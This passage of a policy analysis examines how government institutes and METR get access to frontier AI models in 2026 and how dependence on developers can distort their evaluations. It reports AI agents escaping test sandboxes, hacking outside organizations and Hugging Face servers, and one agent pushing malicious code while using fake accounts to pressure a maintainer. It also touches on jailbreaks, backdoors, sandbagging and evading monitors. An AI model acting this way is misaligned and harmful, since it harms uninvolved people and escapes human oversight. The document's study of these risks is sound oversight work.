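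These powers go far beyond those of AISI or CAISI, but they suit an investigation better than routine testing before each launch. The AI Office can use them only if it finds a company's documents insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk. It is also unclear whether the law covers a model that is still in testing. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The case raised the question of whether the Act applies when a model escapes from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The implementing regulation lets the Commission order urgent measures that keep a model off the market, which suggests that it can act before a launch in some cases, but it would need initial evidence of an infringement.

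So far the AI Office has used Article 91 but apparently not Article 92. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

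By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their letter suggests that no evaluation had begun, or at least that they knew of none. They also complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, which is the problem that Article 92 could solve.

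### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU had good reason to want that power in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology and security companies, through Project Glasswing, and to a few testers, including AISI, which published an evaluation of its hacking abilities the same month. EU bodies had no access, although a model of this kind could threaten computer systems in every member state.

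The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI approached the Commission in May and offered access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Such an offer can win a company goodwill with a future regulator, but it could not replace a test of Mythos.

It is less clear that Anthropic refused access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question. Anthropic did decline an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the Parliament on 6 May that talks had not led to access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes Regnier as promising that the Commission would make sure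 to get access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office could enforce the law in August.

By April, Anthropic had chosen to give access to the British but not yet to the EU, and the AI Office could not legally require it before August. At this stage, no published account attributed the difference to the US government.

### The June export-control directive

That changed on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was available only to approved users. Export controls normally require a company to get a license before sending sensitive technology abroad. US rules also treat giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that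 the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, which it described as the only way to ensure compliance. It presumably could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking customers' nationality.

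The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone could get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled models for jailbreaks this narrow, no developer could release anything. It accepted, however, that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's description of the jailbreak.

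The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

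The order affected national institutes as well as customers. Read literally, "any foreign national" includes the British officials who had helped test Fable's safeguards a few weeks earlier. If the AI Office's powers had already been in force and the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic would have risked an EU fine by refusing and a breach of US export law by agreeing. The EU can use the AI Act to put pressure on a company, but not to make the US government grant a license. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off the models a "kill switch".

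In July the government appeared to extend its influence from one company's models to the industry's choice of approved users. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* recounts a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners that received their restricted cybersecurity models. A White House official replied that the government did not approve AI releases and that companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts may be accurate in a sense, because a company that has just had two models blocked has a strong reason to accept a request it can legally refuse. OpenAI had already limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal".

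### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to Britain's AISI beforehand, although comparable American organizations had received it. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September.

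On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had agreed to in principle in June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its release, but got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement. Both models were already in use, so neither test was pre-deployment. ENISA had Mythos 5 rather than the newer 5.1, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration it had received.

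The AI Office's new powers had been in force for more than five weeks by then, but Anthropic gave ENISA access voluntarily. The powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission and the AI Office, not to ENISA. The prospect of a formal demand may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official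 confirmed the story the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone who relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

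### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British

The published record does not quite establish that the White House request explains the missing Mythos 5.1 test. Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and nobody has published when the White House made it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

Anthropic's announcement of the model offers a partial explanation. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations, and the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give it to more partners at home and abroad. This coordination and the official's remark about a policy for every new model support the view that the government was involved from the start. Anthropic had also promised in June, under the threat of new export controls, to cooperate with Washington on future models.

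OpenAI's conduct complicates this explanation, because it released GPT-6 Astra the same week and had given AISI the model beforehand. The White House wanted to test models before the British did, not to exclude them permanently, so American officials may have finished testing Astra in time for AISI to receive it before release. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI after its experience in June, or may have had its own reasons for keeping the first release small.

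AISI's criticism of the company is a less likely reason for the missing model. In August, the institute's testers had caught AI agents taking unauthorized actions in the lab. Some of those agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI still gave AISI its next model.

Anthropic has not said whether it received an instruction, acted on a request or decided for itself. If it decided for itself, Parliament could require developers by law to share models before selling them in Britain. Such a law would be much less effective against a US order, because obeying either country would expose the company to penalties in the other. A US order would also not be regulatory capture unless the company had induced the government to issue it. Anthropic opposed the June order, the only one publicly known.

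### An exception or a lasting change

The British episode can be seen as a brief exception that ended well. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, Fable's safeguards before their launch and GPT-6 Astra in September. It lost its priority for 17 days, measured from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, and one major model reached users without AISI testing it. The US government reversed its decision after an ally complained. Developers also benefit from a capable outside tester. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" partly because he considers AISI's overall capacity greater than CAISI's.

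Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, saw the same event as "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks no serious British strategy can rely on AISI for more than two years.

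McBride made that prediction before the October reversal, which counts against it to some extent. But although the US government gave way on one request, it kept all the means it had used and could make the request again. The Commerce Department can still reimpose export controls, and Executive Order 14409 still calls for American testing first.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. It examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection rules. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay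 any public releases, though they gave several models only to selected users. The causes were inferred from public sources, and the data end before the June directive, so the conclusion about national security is an informed judgment rather than a statistical result.

AISI still has access to most models, and nothing so far shows that it will lose that access for good. But that access can now be interrupted even without a dispute with a developer, because the US government can also cut it off. In Emerson's terms, AISI depends on both the developers and the government, and it has much less to offer the government, which has its own testers.

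The Next Web suggested testing which reading is right by checking whether Anthropic's next frontier model after Mythos 5.1 reached AISI before release. Pre-release access to one model would not settle the question, because the British institute might receive it only after a long American review, with too little time left to test it properly. The dates on which each institute received the model would be better evidence than a minister's assurance that access continues.

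### The international network and members without agreements

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of institutes began under another name in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to Christoph, it develops shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. It does not supply models to test, so for early access each institute needs its own agreement with a developer or, in the EU's case, a law.

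Without an agreement, what an institute can test varies with how the developer distributes the model.

| Kind of model | What the institute can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Run it privately, remove its safeguards and inspect its internal workings | Test it before the developer publishes the weights |
| Closed, on general sale | Ask questions as a customer and measure the answers and refusals | Inspect the weights or get a version without safeguards |
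| Closed, for approved partners only | Read evaluations that other testers publish | Test it, even after release |
| Unreleased | Rely on whatever others choose to share | Test it |

Open-weight models give such an institute the most freedom. CAISI, for example, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its weights. Open models also show roughly what closed models could do a few months earlier. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute in Nairobi or Singapore could therefore study dangerous capabilities on an open model, but only after closed models with similar capabilities were already in use. It would learn nothing about the safeguards on a particular closed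 model, because each developer builds its own.

An institute that tests Fable through an ordinary customer account also leaves its questions with Anthropic, the company it is assessing. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect and study attempts to misuse the model. The EU's power to have logging switched off solves this problem for the AI Office, but other members of the network would have to negotiate for the same protection.

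Models restricted to approved partners are the hardest for institutes to obtain, because companies often restrict them for being dangerous. While the EU was waiting for access to Mythos, its officials could read AISI's published evaluation but could not run their own tests, for instance on software that European hospitals or power companies use. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and several other national institutes have adopted it. With Inspect, a small institute can prepare the same tests as AISI at little cost and have them ready for the day it gets access.

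## How dependence on a company can distort an evaluation

An institute that gets access to a model still has to test it largely on the developer's terms. The developer chooses the model version, the length of the test and the documents the institute receives, and may have the right to read the report before publication. Each choice can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, even if nobody at the company intends that. A tester who expects to need access to the company's next model may also hesitate over what to publish.

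### Where the company's choices enter a test

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and test results describe only the checkpoint the tester received. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change a great deal in the weeks before release, so the tested version may differ too much from the one customers get.

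Testers often have little time. AISI and Apollo, a private testing organization, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

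The developer also decides how much to disclose about the model. OpenAI once gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is useful if true, but a tester with only the attestation cannot check how the company reached those results or whether it tried hard enough to bring out dangerous behavior.

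The developer runs the model on its own servers and can limit how many questions a tester asks, which may leave the tester with too few answers for a reliable estimate. Large tests are also expensive. Developers measure use in tokens, short pieces of text, and METR acknowledges that several companies have given it tokens as well as access.

A company's right to review an evaluation before publication has varied, even for the same company and evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published a much larger assessment under terms that still let Anthropic redact non-public information but allowed METR to tell readers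 when it had done so. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what had been cut from an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

Developers have good reasons for many of these limits. Outsiders have worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and a leaked method for getting around a safeguard would help attackers. Supervising visitors also takes staff away from other work. So a restriction is poor evidence that a company is hiding something, but it affects the test in the same way whatever the company's motive.

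### Three levels of access

The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make it more concrete. They separately categorized access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combined these categories into the levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

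| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Outline of the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Behavior that only rare prompts set off; abilities that prompting fails to bring out |
| AL2 | Further training on the tester's data, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | How the company ran its tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance; selective reporting of the company's tests |
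| AL3 | The model's internal calculations, unrestricted further training, the safety filters themselves | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | Changes before release; flaws in the test itself |

At AL1 the tester has black-box access and can see only what goes in and what comes out. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in a thousand times, the tester would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer. At AL2 the tester can see the probability of each word, and for a short answer can read the one-in-a-thousand figure directly. AL2 also allows fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on examples the tester chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that safety training had suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of what a determined misuser could get from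 the model.

Some problems are very hard to find from a model's outputs alone. The model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, or it might sandbag, doing badly on purpose when it detects a test. AL3 lets testers look for signs of both in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It also gives them the full records of the company's own tests. Without those records, a tester who sees ten reported runs can't tell whether the company did only ten or picked the best ten out of fifty.

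More access can also make testers less likely to call a harmless model dangerous, because they can repeat a surprising result and see how the company got its own results. But generous access in one respect doesn't make up for limits in another. For example, a tester with full access to a model's internal workings but only three days to use it would have little chance to apply the slower methods that such access permits.

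Charnock and colleagues believe that the EU code requires at least AL1 and that companies could clearly provide AL2. By that standard, the Sonnet 4.5 tests were too short to meet even the lowest level. As far as the researchers knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. They relied on published reports, so companies may have granted more access than those reports show, and they admit that others could interpret the code differently. The levels are most useful for reporting what a test involved, since "AISI tested the model" could describe a few days of questions or months of work on its internals.

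### How a short test can miss a capability

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

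Suppose the model's true chance of completing the attack was 0.3 in any one attempt, and the attempts were independent. The chance that three attempts would all fail is 0.7³, or about 0.34, while for ten attempts it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. An institute with time for only three attempts would therefore have had about one chance in three of reporting that the model never completed the attack.

A report of "no successes" also rules out less than it may seem to. A model that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three attempts out of three about one time in twenty. With ten attempts, the same is true of a model that succeeds 26% of the time. Even that rate would be alarming for a cyberattack, because the attacker can try again.

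Evaluators can miss a capability when the test window is short, but two features of AISI's test reduce that risk. First, attempts can run in parallel, so a week may be enough for ten of them if the test is ready and the developer allows enough traffic. Ten attempts could use up to a billion tokens, since AISI allowed 100 million for each. Second, AISI recorded how far each attempt got. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even three failed attempts would probably have shown that Mythos Preview could get deep into the network.

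Assuming the attempts are independent, on the other hand, makes the calculation too optimistic. If the testers give a model a badly chosen tool or a confusing instruction, it may fail every attempt for the same reason, and seven more attempts won't help. Finding and fixing such a mistake takes time with the model. The token limit may also have lowered the score, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit and AISI expected a larger budget to raise its score further.

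The test could also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Settling that question would require a better simulation rather than deeper access to the model.

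The version tested also mattered. In AISI's evaluation, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier checkpoint had failed. The rise on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally able versions would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. Together with the success on Cooling Tower, though, it suggests a real improvement. If a developer supplied the older checkpoint for testing but released the newer one, the institute's report would be accurate only for the older one.

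### Publishing or staying silent

An evaluation can also go wrong after the testing is over. Imagine an institute that has found something damaging about a company's model. Publishing has a public value, B. It may also add to the risk that the company will refuse access next time, and q is that added probability. If future access is worth V, publishing has an expected cost of q × V, and the institute publishes if

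B > qV

The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose B = 5 and V = 20. The institute publishes when q is 0.1, because the expected loss, qV, is 2, which is less than B, but stays silent when q is 0.3, because the expected loss rises to 6. The threshold between publishing and staying silent is q = B/V, which is 0.25 in this example.

An institute that depends on a company can stay silent even if the company never threatens it. The institute reacts to the risk it believes it is running, so an unfounded fear produces the same silence as a real threat. Silence caused by an unfounded fear would be an effect of dependence but not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the company would have made no effort to cause it.

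Institutes can also soften a finding instead of dropping it. Suppose a milder version reduces B from 5 to 4 and q from 0.3 to 0.1. The full version then has a net value of 5 − 6 = −1, publishing nothing is worth 0, and the milder version is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The institute would choose the milder version, and readers would see a published criticism without knowing that a sharper one had existed. Institutes are most likely to drop minor findings, because a small B is easily outweighed.

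An institute has two reasons not to stay silent. If it never criticizes anyone, it loses its reputation and, with it, much of the value of its access. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims also needs a tester with a record of independence, which is the reverse dependence in Emerson's second equation. Both reasons make publishing less risky in practice, but they matter little for a small finding whose omission outsiders wouldn't notice.

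METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an evaluator's own account, provides the best direct evidence on this point. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information, and METR noted the redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

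METR said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, and METR stood by its conclusions, but it mentioned these omissions when describing how its relationships influenced it. They are also the kind of low-value finding that, in the model, an institute drops first.

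The pilot also let a company leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company joined, disliked what it saw and left. If one did, the four companies in the report would seem more representative of the industry than they are.

METR's experience matters to public bodies, though it isn't one itself, because they use the same kind of access. It also works with some of them directly, through a partnership with AISI and technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

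### AISI's August incident report

AISI, a public institute, did publish damaging findings in August 2026. During a hacking test from 25 to 28 July, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, caused no real-world harm. Cyber Daily reports that AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

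AISI disclosed an episode that embarrassed two of its suppliers, but its report was partly about its own mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. According to Out-Law, the technical report listed five factors that may have contributed to the episode, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

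The episode is also a weak test of the model. The agents had targeted outsiders who might have noticed and complained, so silence would have been risky as well as wrong. With V at 20 and q at 0.3, the institute publishes any finding with a value above 6, and an attack on uninvolved people would surely exceed that. A better test would be a finding known only to AISI and the developer that embarrassed only the developer and harmed no outsiders.

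Later events are only weak evidence about q. OpenAI continued to cooperate, but its agents had been responsible for only a couple of the actions. Anthropic had more reason to be annoyed, but the White House request is a more likely explanation for the missing test of Mythos 5.1. On 23 October, less than two weeks after news that Washington had restored AISI's early access, AISI (2026) published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack. AISI could have waited if it was afraid of losing that access again. Anthropic had also done its own analysis, which suggests it was willing to treat the matter as a shared technical problem.

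### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is a harder test because the most important evidence came from inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff there. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

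Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and had no veto over publication (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described this arrangement as "employee-like access" and specified that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. As far as Anthropic's payments go, METR meets the financial condition. Its operational independence is more doubtful, since the six could not have done the work without Anthropic's systems.

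The main question was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did more of the research. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check much of the reasoning behind its conclusions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

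METR also used its access to criticize Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The dispute was over a small difference in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been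 more informative, a criticism that only a reader of the private version could have made.

The case shows that an evaluator can depend on a company for nearly all its evidence and still publish a conclusion the company may not like. The evaluator also had some reason to expect that it could, because Anthropic had not excluded METR after earlier criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR's list of publications shows that it later tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and METR's access at Anthropic grew from August.

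METR's case may not apply to other evaluators. In September Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, and had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, so dropping METR soon afterward would have been embarrassing. METR also had commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months and could work with several other developers. A small national institute with one agreement would have more to lose.

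Outsiders also cannot tell whether the redactions removed only trade secrets. A passage could describe a valuable training method and also make the company look careless, so redacting it would protect a trade secret and spare the company embarrassment. To act on METR's estimate, the AI Office would have to trust METR's reading of evidence the Office could not see, or demand that evidence under Article 91.

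Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to safety standards that rest on opaque judgment of this kind. She points out that companies don't make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Her objection applies even to an evaluator with complete access and no fear of the company. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it. Secrecy also makes it harder to detect when an evaluator has softened a conclusion, because nobody outside can compare its wording with the strength of the evidence.

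### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators learn much from talking with a company's staff, but an access agreement cannot guarantee that staff will be candid. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published its report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group.

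OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR and had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

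OpenAI could have objected to how Korbak shared information without objecting to METR's investigation, and he could still see the sharing as part of his job. OpenAI did not specify the violation, so outsiders can't judge whether he broke a reasonable rule or the company used the rule to punish him. Even if Korbak's account is true, it doesn't explain why the other two lost their jobs.

The model of publishing and silence doesn't cover this case well, because the company penalized its own employees and not the evaluator. METR kept working publicly with OpenAI material. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They may have done most of the work before the dismissals, so publication is only modest evidence that the relationship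 survived.

The dismissed researchers worried that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If they were right, the effect would be hard to see from outside. An engineer who used to mention awkward results might now answer only the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would have the same model and contract as before, but wouldn't know what else to ask.

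## Experts, evidence and conflicts of interest

Public bodies hire from the AI companies they assess mainly because former employees know how developers train models, which tests they run internally and where those tests tend to go wrong. Companies publish little of this, and people who have worked at one know what to ask its current staff. Public bodies also have few other places to recruit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert panel, reported in July that private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

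### Recruitment and pay

AISI has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* put AISI's technical staff at more than 100 and its public funding at £100 million. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure covers all employees, so the two numbers don't show which body has more technical staff.

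They differ more clearly in how they hire. AISI can pay above standard government rates. In autumn 2025 the AI Office still had key leadership posts to fill, and its rigid pay scales left little room to compete with private employers. Some candidates took other jobs during its internal procedures, which lasted months. That was before the AI Office could enforce the AI Act, and it may have filled the posts since. If it hasn't, its new powers will be hard to use, because an official who obtains a model's weights needs colleagues or outside experts who know how to examine them.

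Recruits from AI companies also bring contacts there. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the American think tank CEPA, says that hiring from DeepMind and other labs helped AISI build trust with companies. She wrote this favorable account as a Google Public Policy Fellow, which ties her to one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

Trust between former colleagues can help or harm an evaluation. An engineer may speak more frankly to a former colleague who now tests models for a government institute, but the tester may find it harder to call the engineer careless. This is the cultural capture that Kwak described in finance. A recruit may also still own shares in the old employer, or hope to return for a higher salary, and so have a personal reason to avoid offending the company even when the institute has none.

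AISI's record suggests that its recruits do find fault with their former employers. CEPA reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In GPT-5 it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. But a company benefits from learning about such flaws privately, so AISI's August report on the AI agents that attacked real organizations is better evidence of its independence.

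Neither The Decoder nor CEPA counts how many people have moved between institutes and companies. CEPA mentions one departure: Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is now founding an AI startup in San Francisco. A single case can't show whether the prospect of a company job affects how staff treat companies. To make that possible to assess, an institute would have to publish where its recruits worked before, where departing staff went next, and how much time passed between the two jobs. It could also disclose whether staff may keep shares in companies they test. Anthropic's own standard for outside evaluators prohibits them from holding such shares.

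### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and keep their existing jobs. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. The panel's task is to synthesize existing research, so the members do not test models themselves.

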